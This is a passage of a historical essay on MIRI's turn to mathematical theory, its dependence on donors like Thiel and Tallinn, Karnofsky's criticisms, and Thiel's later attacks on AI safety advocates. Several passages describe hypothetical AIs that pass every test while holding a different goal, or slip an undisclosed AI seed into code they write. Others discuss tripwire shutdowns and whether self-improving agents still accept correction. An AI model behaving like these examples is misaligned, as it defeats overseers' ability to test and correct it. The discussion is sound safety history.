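Research on self-trust continues on a small scale. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They asked when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would not want to rewrite itself.

Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then an equally valuable plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one decision never has to trust the decisions of a later self.

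Their second theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent with a worse outcome. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it should press red this time too, and it ends up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem rules these cases out by assumption, and Demski and colleagues admitted that this came close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. They then tried weaker assumptions, but called their results sketches and wrote that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice.

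Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for people to work on these problems, suggested keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed and letting the AI become powerful within it. Its designers might then find it easier to argue that the AI would behave well, but they would give up unlimited self-improvement.

Engineers have meanwhile built programs that improve themselves without solving the problem. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a 2025 paper, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proofs, on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice". The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a new version and tests that version on programming tasks. This is the experimental approach that MIRI had decided against, and it does produce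 better coding agents. But the tests don't measure whether a new version would still accept correction, which was the property MIRI wanted an agent to preserve.

Proofs may yet return in a more modest form. The computer scientist Nada Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models has made it worth requiring a program to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself. Such proofs could guarantee that a rewritten program keeps some precisely stated property, but nobody has yet defined "good for humanity" precisely enough for a proof to cover it.

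## Did dependence on a few donors push the institute towards theory?

Mathematics about ideal agents is convenient work for a charity that depends on donations, because it needs almost no equipment and few donors can tell whether it is going well. The institute's funding might therefore explain its research, but people who offer this explanation can mean quite different things, and we would expect different evidence for each.

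| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Donors wanted theory | Requests for it, or gifts that they marked for it |
| Undemanding donors left the founder free | No milestones, and research that follows the staff's own views, including their changes of mind |
| The budget could buy thinkers but not laboratories | Experiments once there was more money |
| Yudkowsky already believed in theory | The main ideas in print before the large gifts |
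| The theory attracted its own donors | New donors who arrive because of the mathematics |

More than one of these could be true. A founder with firm views, for instance, would do best with donors who asked for nothing.

### What the donors asked for

The known appeals, interviews and grant descriptions contain no direct evidence that any donor told the institute to work on theory. Donors' wishes might have come up at the October 2013 meeting, because Karnofsky opened it by asking what the staff were doing and why, but in MIRI's transcript neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky mentioned them. Muehlhauser said he had moved from strategy to technical research partly because nobody else would do the technical work. He also expected that some things about strategy could be learned only by trying to design a Friendly AI, and he found that technical problems attracted cleverer people.

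That is weak evidence on its own, since a director is unlikely to tell critics that a wealthy donor chose his research. Three donors also held a majority on the board by spring 2011 and could have steered the institute privately.

The timing gives a stronger reason to doubt that Thiel pushed the institute towards theory. His first donation match opened in December 2005, and MIRI announced its turn to mathematics in April 2013, more than seven years later. In the meantime, the institute spent his money on other things. In public he described a goal without specifying a method. At the 2009 Summit, according to The New Atlantis, he said that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". In the winter of 2009–10, the institute offered other donors a list of research proposals to choose from, and most of them left the choice to the staff.

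Tallinn is more likely than Thiel to have influenced the research. He discussed the institute with Karnofsky by phone and email in May 2011, and the two edited the record together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research output, and that the institute's most important contribution had been to point out the problem of Friendly AI. When Karnofsky asked whether he would rather see it raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn chose tools and gave the example of a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it started to behave abnormally.

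Three months later, the institute's strategic plan made research its top priority. Tallinn was by then one of its largest donors, so his preference may have helped. But Muehlhauser had arrived that spring with his own ideas about research, and Karnofsky had been urging the staff to produce something. Tallinn's tripwire is also closer to engineering than to work on Löb's theorem, although he counted the institute's decision theory as another useful tool. In the conversation, he didn't make funding conditional on his wishes, and he thought the institute already had enough money for what it was doing.

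MIRI had also set up a research fund with money from the sale of the Summit, so it had some money for its turn to mathematics that didn't come from donors. It committed itself to mathematics just as it acquired this money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors were pushing it in that direction.

### The same donors, different research

Thiel was already a leading donor when the institute started paying programmers to work on OpenCog in 2008. The project began under Emerson and faded under Vassar, and there is no sign that Thiel influenced either decision. The institute's attitude to building AI changed when Vassar took over from Emerson, while Thiel remained its patron.

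DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, is a second test. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit that August and went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel there. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel played. By his own account, he got Thiel's attention by talking about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and Tallinn both became early investors in DeepMind.

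Legg could easily have become the kind of researcher MIRI wanted. He took the dangers of AI seriously, and he had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of machine superintelligence under Hutter, whose ideal agent AIXI later became a starting point for MIRI. But DeepMind built systems and tested them. In 2013, the year MIRI turned to mathematics, DeepMind reported a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and that beat an expert human player at three of them. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for hundreds of millions of dollars.

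So two of the institute's largest donors were also willing to pay for experiments. This is strong evidence against the idea that they wanted theory for its own sake, but it may still have mattered whether they gave the money or invested it. Founders Fund bought shares in DeepMind, which would rise in value only if later investors could see that the company was making progress. Thiel's gifts to the institute left him with nothing to sell. DeepMind's founders therefore had a commercial reason to produce demonstrations, while the institute could go for years without producing any.

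The comparison can't separate this pressure from the founders' own preferences. Hassabis had designed video games and studied the brain, and would probably have run experiments whoever funded him. He and his partners also chose to start a company, knowing what investors would expect.

### What half a million dollars a year could buy

The institute's budget in early 2011 was far below the several million dollars a year that its staff thought a full Friendly AI project might need. Theory was cheaper. A workshop cost about $5,000, so MIRI could have held 16 for the cost of Yudkowsky's salary for one year.

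But the institute didn't need several million dollars to run experiments. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. They used two graphics cards made for video games, and the training took less than a week. The institute could have afforded the cards many times over, and it had paid two programmers in 2008, when it had less money. But it lacked people who wanted to do this kind of work and knew how, and it wasn't looking for them.

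The institute's spending roughly doubled between 2010 and 2012, yet at the end of that period it chose to do mathematical research rather than experiments.

Muehlhauser thought that a shortage of money had held theory back. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky's criticisms, he said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it could not yet assemble a Friendly AI team, which would require at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute still had not reached that sum when it turned to theory in 2013, with short workshops and very few researchers. Its small budget explains the programme's modest scale better than its focus on theory.

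### What Yudkowsky already believed

The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is how much he had published before Thiel's first match. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, a draft of a paper on the organisation of general intelligence in 2002 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. The last proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. All three are attempts to work out what an advanced AI should be like before anyone can build one. By May 2004 the institute also had its policy of finishing the theory of Friendliness before building the AI.

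Yudkowsky kept returning to theory while the institute was busy with other things. His biography on the website of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book he contributed to, dates from his time at *Overcoming Bias*, between late 2006 and early 2009. It describes his work as extending decision theory to agents that change their own source code, with human rationality as a secondary interest. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he later recalled that he had once set everything else aside to get a year of Friendly AI work done with Marcello Herreshoff. When the institute finally turned to theory, Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been the goal "for roughly a decade". He was writing to please them, but the earlier documents support his claim.

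Yudkowsky also had his own reason to distrust experiments, which he explained to Jacob Steinhardt in the October 2013 meeting. He accepted that if someone draws 1,000 balls at random from a barrel containing a very large number of them and finds no bad ones, the next ball will probably be good too. But he did not think this reasoning applied to an AI that has become much more capable, because it can do things that it could not do in any of the tests.

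He gave the example of an AI whose real goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so it passes 10,000 tests and its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiley faces. The programmers had misunderstood its goal, which never changed, and none of their tests could have revealed the mistake.

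Steinhardt and Amodei thought this was a strange AI to worry about. Steinhardt argued that a system so easily upset by a change in its circumstances would fail long before it became dangerous, because the world changes all the time. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI with false beliefs would soon run into trouble, but he saw no such check on its goals. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make wrong predictions, whereas one with the wrong goal can still predict everything correctly. Persuasive or not, this argument is about AI, and Yudkowsky would have had the same reason to make it if a university had been paying him.

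His early convictions do not fully explain what MIRI did after 2013, though. In 2001 he was also planning a programming language, and in 2004 the institute announced a project to write the first AGI. By the time of the meeting he was calling *Creating Friendly AI* "horrible", and he had set coherent extrapolated volition aside as too difficult to work on. The habit of reasoning about advanced AI in advance lasted from 2001, but the particular mathematics came later.

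He was also candid about why MIRI had emphasized the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He said it might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all, but he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, unlike almost everything else in Friendly AI. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still thought researchers would have to overcome the obstacle. In this case MIRI was looking for a problem that would attract mathematicians, and who funded the research probably made little difference.

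### Karnofsky asks for results

Karnofsky, who advised donors for a living, was the nearest thing the institute had to a funder who demanded evidence. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

Karnofsky explained why in the interview of February 2011. He saw little that was impressive, by which he meant something many people had tried to do and few had managed. The institute had no patents or commercial products, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He didn't believe the mission strictly required any of these things, but he thought that staff with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into achievements outsiders would recognise. Trying to do so, he argued, would also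 make them accountable to something other than their own intuitions. He suggested selling products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation.

The staff agreed that an outsider could reasonably wait for more evidence, and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were much less willing to develop products. Their mission was to see a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and publishing ideas generally useful for building AGI might help the wrong project finish first. Karnofsky doubted that the risk outweighed the benefits. The staff said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

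Translation, one of the areas Karnofsky considered harmless, has since turned out not to be so harmless. In 2017, Google researchers working on it invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It would have been hard to know in 2011 which commercial inventions were safe to release. Secrecy removes the danger of releasing an unsafe one, but it also removes a check on the organisation, because outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding discoveries or has made none.

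Tallinn took the institute's side when he spoke to Karnofsky that May. Karnofsky objected that the work came too early, and compared it to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. This made him think like someone with a terminal disease, who would rather try something too early than do nothing. When Karnofsky then asked about commercial products, Tallinn said this was like requiring a cure for the disease to be useful in another area too.

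Abstract theory let the institute publish without helping its rivals much. Academics can check a theorem about when an ideal agent can trust its successor, but the theorem is of little use to a company rushing to build AGI. Muehlhauser later described MIRI's work as research it could safely publish. Fear of speeding up AI may well have pushed the institute towards mathematics more than any donor did.

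### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012) made a longer case against the institute on LessWrong that May. He asked readers to suppose that it had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched it on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this plan would place "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He also thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

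Karnofsky proposed a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car. He thought a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful without wanting anything, and that it would help people design a safe agent, probably making any earlier theory obsolete. He complained that the institute seemed to have ignored the idea.

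Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer but thought that designing a safe one would not be much easier. In the 2013 meeting he imagined asking such a system to write the code for a protein-engineering facility that people could use to cure malaria. The code might also contain the seed of a small AI, which the system had not classed as worth mentioning, and the system's explanation might be too hard for anyone to follow. A systems administrator who read the 2012 post made the more practical point that, to save time, they usually let a program act on its answers once it answered a question reliably. Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first, but companies soon did much the same with language models, which began by answering questions and now carry out long tasks by themselves.

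Karnofsky also complained that the institute did too little theory and mainly talked about it. Its core staff seemed to him to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books. He had read most of what the institute had published, and he was writing more than six years after Thiel's first match, so his complaint is some evidence that dependence on a few donors had not pushed the institute towards theory by then.

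He said that he knew of no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views. From hearing Thiel speak at the Summits, he suspected that Thiel disagreed with them and gave because of the Summit or to encourage ambitious technology in general. If so, Thiel was funding a theory that he had not set out to support.

Muehlhauser read a draft before Karnofsky published it. He replied that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in its writings. He promised to address both kinds. But he thought commercial products would distract the staff from their main work, and he admitted that forecasts about the next 30 years could not provide quick feedback.

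### Who could say no?

Karnofsky had advised people who cared about the cause to withhold money from the institute and set it aside for other organisations working on threats to human survival. Contributions nevertheless rose by about half in 2012. They might have risen further without him, but the institute clearly had enough supporters who disagreed with him to go on as it wished. This is the best evidence that its donors affected the research, because their support left it free to turn down a critic whom an ordinary charity would have had to satisfy.

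Yudkowsky described an earlier benefit of this freedom in his comment under the 2012 post. He said he had known he couldn't run the institute, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. It survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because "the funding was available nonetheless". Muehlhauser pointed out that many of his improvements had cost very little. When he became executive director and called the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The donors' patience had also let the institute put off some cheap and obvious improvements.

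Any donor who wanted to judge the research had little information. Brandon Reinhart studied the institute's finances in 2011 and recommended in *SIAI* that the institute occasionally tell supporters what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on. He also asked how donors would be able to verify the value of the core research in the coming years.

Some supporters had a reason not to care much about results. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on the argument that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make the institute the best charity. If success would save eight billion lives and a gift raises the chance of it by one in a million, the gift saves 8,000 lives on average. If several years without results persuade the donor that the true figure is one in ten million, the gift still saves 800, far more than the same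 money could save elsewhere, so a donor who reasons this way will hardly ever find a reason to stop. The institute rejected the argument when Karnofsky raised it in 2011, and told him that other people might use it on the institute's behalf.

But the donors' lack of demands cannot explain the turn to theory by itself, because it also allowed the institute to run a conference, pay for OpenCog, publish essays on rationality and plan a panel on nutrition. The staff could do what they wanted, so explaining why they ended up with mathematics requires looking at what they believed.

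### What happens when scientists get freedom

In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the effect of such freedom on biologists by comparing two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses promising scientists, pays them for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, usually pays for a specific project with stated aims, reviews it sooner and is less forgiving.

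They compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had been about equally successful beforehand. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators produced nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1% as one would expect from the comparison group. They also produced more flops, and their research moved further from their earlier topics. HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so some of the difference may reflect its skill in spotting people who were about to do well.

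The finding that freedom leads people to explore, with more successes and more failures, probably applies to the institute too. It makes Thiel's willingness to fund odd ideas look more sensible than a committee might have thought in 2005. But the study compared two groups of working biologists, most of whom could test their ideas in a laboratory, so it can't show that unrestricted funding leads to theory.

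HHMI is also more demanding than the institute's donors were. It appoints investigators who have already done excellent work, and after about five years a panel of leading scientists decides whether to renew their support. By February 2011 Thiel had been giving for five years, and the staff admitted that they had little to show outsiders. An HHMI panel would have asked hard questions at that point, but the institute heard them from Karnofsky, who had no grant to withdraw.

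### Donors from the same community

In a 2024 paper on the research culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism and in threats to human survival had formed a self-sustaining community. Its web forums and career advice bring in new members, who then produce the forecasts and research that the community finds convincing, and its prize competitions reward more work of the same kind. On this account, donors do not need to give researchers instructions, because both have learned from the same sources which problems matter.

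The institute was an early and much smaller example. LessWrong supplied many of its visiting fellows, some of its research and a good part of its small donations. In late 2012 the Singularity Institute named Mihály Barasz as both a workshop participant and a matching donor. He would have had little need to tell the researchers what he wanted, since he was one of them. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic told a researcher at the institute that such freedom was "the dream of every researcher on the planet", and asked why the institute's projects deserved the money. The researcher answered that some people liked the earlier papers and thought the topic was the most important in the world.

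A charity that recruits donors from its own readers risks hearing mostly from people who already agree with it. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, who had some experience of the foundation behind Wikipedia, said the foundation actively sought small donations to limit large donors' influence. Small donations protect a charity from the whims of a single rich donor, but they would have done less for the institute, whose small donors were often at least as committed to its ideas as Thiel was.

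Ahmed and her colleagues were describing a field with far more money and many more organisations, and they did not measure whether funding changed anyone's research. The evidence that the institute's mathematics brought in new donors before the turn is also modest. Barasz is the clearest case. In its winter 2012 appeal, the institute openly asked supporters to pay for a move from movement-building to research, and they met the target. But Edwin Evans and Rob Zahra, who also backed that match, had been giving since 2004 and 2007, when the institute had hardly any mathematics to offer.

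## When and why did Thiel turn away?

Thiel's foundation made its last known grant to MIRI in 2014. Thiel later remembered losing faith in the group by 2015, and by January 2023 he was attacking it in public. His 2023 criticisms may not explain why the known grants ended eight or nine years earlier, though people often treat these events as a single break.

### The end of the grants

MIRI's list of contributors implies that the foundation had in effect stopped giving to MIRI by the spring of 2021, but the foundation had not run out of money. According to ProPublica, it spent about $48 million on charitable work from 2015 to 2020 and still had net assets of nearly $44 million at the end of 2024.

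But MIRI could have lost its grant without any quarrel, because the foundation may have been moving away from science in general. In 2016 the foundation's best-paid employees included a scientific director and a senior vice president, who together earned about $403,000. Neither appears on the returns for 2017 or later, which list only programme managers as paid staff.

Neither Thiel nor MIRI seems to have publicly explained why the grants ended. In *The Church of Silicon*, Baker writes that Thiel now regrets funding Yudkowsky's research, but quotes nothing from Thiel to support this.

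### What Thiel remembered

Thiel gave his fullest account of his disenchantment in a January 2023 talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes the passage. Thiel said that when he got involved, about 20 years earlier, people had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power but not yet about AI. They thought a machine smarter than any human would be somewhat dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but their outlook was still utopian. As he remembered it, the Singularity Institute wanted faster progress and just a little care.

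Thiel said that by 2015 the group no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before. It had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", he said, referring to the festival in the Nevada desert, and he sensed that it had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He read aloud part of a post Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022, which he said finally confirmed his suspicion.

In that post Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of making AI share human goals, so people should at least help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He published the post on April Fools' Day but was at least half serious. He measured dignity by how much someone improved humanity's odds of survival, so acting with dignity meant continuing useful safety work. The lines Thiel read out are despairing, but they contain no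 call to slow AI down.

In this passage, Thiel remembered the institute as part of a movement that was pushing for AI. He did not say he had believed it was building an AGI itself, which would be a stronger claim and harder to defend. He also did not mention his own money.

The institute's own history partly supports him, since it was still arguing for faster AI in 2004 and backed OpenCog in 2008. But its caution began earlier than he remembered, with its founding aim of a Friendly AI. People had misgivings about AI in those years too. When Reason interviewed Thiel in 2007, he had to answer Bill Joy's argument for giving up AI.

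"Luddite" is a poor description of MIRI in 2015. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a mission statement from after the change of name, in which MIRI promised "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". An organization that promises such tools expects somebody to build the systems. MIRI still says its purpose is to ensure that AI smarter than humans has a positive impact. Thiel's label fitted Yudkowsky better in March 2023 than it had in 2015, because that month, two months after Thiel's talk, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems.

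Thiel had more reason to feel that the excitement had gone. By 2015 MIRI no longer ran the Summit, where he had regularly met its supporters, and its researchers were holding workshops on Löb's theorem. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had also grown closer under Muehlhauser to the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Thiel was still close enough to this circle in 2013 to speak at the effective altruists' first summit. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post, mentions that appearance but suggests that he had not been very active among them in the decade since.

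Thiel's dates are only approximate. He spoke of the mood around 2003, but his first known donation match for the institute opened in December 2005, and he may be equally vague about when his interest faded. Still, 2015 fits both the grants and what he supported next. OpenAI named him as a backer when it announced its founding in December 2015. Like the institute, OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, but they planned to achieve this by building it.

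Thiel probably began his public attacks a little before the Oxford talk. In a hostile review, *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, agoat4zazzie calls the talk a confusing remake of a speech Thiel gave at Stanford in November 2022.

### A warning to Altman

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Thiel privately warned OpenAI's chief executive at a dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people in the company to believe in the dangers of AI. Thiel said Altman should take this more seriously, but Altman was not much impressed.

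Later that month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid with it, but for a few days the dismissal must have seemed to confirm Thiel's warning. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Their response gave no sign that Yudkowsky had programmed half of them.

### The case against slowing down

In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel said that AI and nuclear weapons have apocalyptic potential and that people should take it seriously. He complains that people worry about the technology but forget the dangers of stopping it.

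Thiel has talked about stagnation for longer than any other danger. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 24 years, so a government can give more to the young without taking anything from the old. Without growth, one group can gain only if another loses, and Thiel expects such a society to become vicious and authoritarian. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024 that there had been no progress on curing dementia in 40 or 50 years, and he blamed regulation for much of the slowdown outside computing. He argued that computing was regulated less because what happened on the internet mostly didn't affect the physical world. Once AI starts to do so, he expects an agency like the American drug regulator to regulate it.

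Thiel also fears what it would take to stop AI. If one company or country stops developing it, another can take the lead, so a halt would have to be worldwide. His example was "global compute governance", meaning international control over the computing power that AI needs. He thought this sounded even worse than the reckless companies it was supposed to restrain. People can leave a badly governed country, and its rivals may show them a better way to live, but a world government would have no rivals and would leave people nowhere to go.

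One can take this argument further than Thiel did with Rogan. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 chips today, and the number halves every year. In ten years it would need about ten chips. Inspectors who began by visiting a few enormous data centres would eventually have to watch small offices, and they could never stop, because the knowledge of how to build the system can't be erased. A modest treaty could therefore lead to permanent surveillance that nobody had planned.

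Thiel's main historical example is nuclear power. India built a bomb in the 1970s with the help of foreign reactor technology. He told Rogan that countries that already had reactors and bombs could then either keep both while denying them to others, which was hard to justify, or set up a world authority to police everyone. They compromised by regulating nuclear power so heavily that new plants became too expensive to build. A LessWrong reader who disagreed with parts of his account added that early civilian reactors descended from military ones designed to make material for weapons, and that the rules then prevented engineers from replacing them with designs that were harder to misuse.

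However, Thiel told Rogan that stagnation had been partly protective. If every technology had kept accelerating, including hypersonic weapons, he said, the world might have blown up. Fear of nuclear weapons has not produced a world government in the eight decades since Hiroshima. By his own account, countries found a clumsy compromise in which they gave up a lot of cheap electricity but stayed independent. A similar compromise on AI seems at least as likely as the tyranny he fears.

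He was inconsistent about China. In 2007 he had feared that the Chinese military might press on with AI if virtuous people stopped. When Rogan made a similar argument in 2024, Thiel replied that the Chinese Communist Party might restrain AI because it was fanatical about control. He thought the party had already restrained its internet companies because it decided that an 80% chance of more power was not worth a 20% risk of losing it. He added that China might not even be competing, so perhaps AI "could still be stopped". He stressed that he was speculating. But if the Chinese government would hold AI back for its own reasons, a halt would not require a world government.

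Thiel was also more critical of the AI industry than one might expect from an investor. He found it plausible that companies would promise to be ethical and then cut corners. He said he disliked the effective altruists but thought they were winning the arguments. He also said that if the industry's best story was that humans were headed for the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too.

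Thiel's disagreement with Yudkowsky may come down to how powerful AI will be. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that AI was probably about as important as the internet in the late 1990s. If so, it would be absurd to halt AI worldwide for the sake of safety. If AI could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, even a harsh world government might be the lesser evil, because people sometimes overthrow tyrants. Thiel's best answer would be that a world tyranny with modern surveillance might never end.

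### The Antichrist lectures

On 15 September 2025, Thiel gave the first of four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition takes power before the end of the world. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which summarised a Washington Post report based on recordings, Thiel described the Antichrist as someone who talks constantly about existential risk and calls for strong regulation, and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the day after the first lecture.

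Thiel also made the milder charge that Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Bostrom are "legionnaires of the antichrist", according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains the idea in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, legionnaires sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, and so they help create treaties and agencies that a tyrant could later take over.

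Apart from the theology, this is much the same argument that Thiel had made to Rogan. He added the theology because, as Baker quotes him saying, without the biblical context "you will never find it scary enough". Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, defends the lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* as a way of using old models to think about new problems.

Thiel's interest in religion was not new either. In 2014 the Thiel Foundation paid out about $729,000 through Imitatio, its programme on the ideas of René Girard, the religious thinker who had been Thiel's mentor at Stanford. That was nearly three times what it gave MIRI that year.

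Thiel uses the Greek word *katechon*, or restrainer, for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and he gives this role to the United States. But he accepts that a country strong enough to prevent a world tyranny is also strong enough to impose one, and he considers America the natural candidate for both roles.

Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. In Paris he treated technology regulation and global governance as signs of the end times, according to Fortune (2026). He then turned to a more prominent opponent than Yudkowsky, Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, published in May, was about protecting people in the age of AI. Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel, speaking at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, accused the pope of unintentionally serving as a Chinese communist agent by calling for regulation.

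Thiel's latest known lectures were in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he accused Obama and the Pope of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", close to what he had told Altman three years earlier. By then Altman had publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

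### The replies

In his best-known reply to the lectures, which Baker quotes, Yudkowsky dryly pointed out that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. David Gibson, a scholar of religion at Fordham University, also doubts the theology. According to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026), he thinks Thiel misreads Pope Benedict XVI and mostly offers a standard American evangelical worldview. Neither reply addresses the secular worry that fear of AI could lead to tyranny.

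In an Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty to stop the race for superintelligence by restraining all the companies at once. He is therefore not trying to "stop all science", to use Thiel's phrase from the first lecture. Governments have banned biological weapons by treaty without creating a world government, but that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A treaty on superintelligence that was weak enough for Thiel to accept might not stop anyone from building it.

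The Oxford talk divided readers of *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a post on LessWrong. One complained that Thiel had misquoted a paper by Bostrom and had given no argument about whether AI was dangerous. Another sided with Thiel, arguing that engineers should keep building and deal with harmful side effects as they appear. This reader asked whether specialists had ever successfully planned a technology's safety before it existed, and said they had not done so even for nuclear bombs. Another reader answered that this was partly why Yudkowsky expected disaster. Yudkowsky fears a sudden jump in AI, while Robin Hanson is calmer because he expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix problems along the way.

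A researcher on existential risk responded to the same talk in *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). The title's claim has a good economic reason behind it, because a company that gambles with everyone's lives keeps the profits if it succeeds but bears only a tiny part of the loss if it fails. Competition alone therefore gives it too little reason to be careful.

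Several critics suspect Thiel of self-interest. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, including those who want Palantir, the data company he co-founded, to explain its surveillance software. Self-interest may explain some of his enthusiasm, but it does not easily explain why he told Rogan that AI companies might be selling propaganda. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if regulators are working for the Antichrist, there is no point in asking whether a particular rule is well designed.

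### Which explanation fits?

Thiel's beliefs changed less than his tone. In 2007 he already opposed halting AI development, for much the same reasons he gave later, but he saw the people working on AI safety as allies in developing it. He began attacking them publicly once he thought they were winning.

The institute changed too, but the timing fits his explanation poorly. By 2015 it had given up its conference and its support for programmers, but it still hoped to solve the problem. Yudkowsky's despair became widely known only in about 2022, and he called for a halt a year later. Neither can have caused the grants to end, unless Thiel noticed in conversation what the group had not yet said publicly. That is possible, since he remembered meeting many of them again.

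Thiel and Yudkowsky probably never quite agreed on the aim, but this mattered little while AI was remote. Someone who wants AI soon and someone who wants it safe can support the same conference, and even the same mathematics, when both think AI is decades away. As AI came closer, Yudkowsky concluded that safety meant waiting, which Thiel had rejected from the beginning. This disagreement explains Thiel's hostility better than it explains why he stopped giving. He may have stopped simply because the conference had ended, his foundation was losing its science staff and he had found other AI projects to support.

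## What happened to the institute's money and research after Thiel?

The $250,000 that Thiel's foundation paid MIRI in 2014 was about a fifth of that year's contributions. MIRI does not seem to have struggled to replace it, since contributions rose by 28% in 2015, according to the Form 990 figures that ProPublica reproduces.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
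|---|---|---|---|
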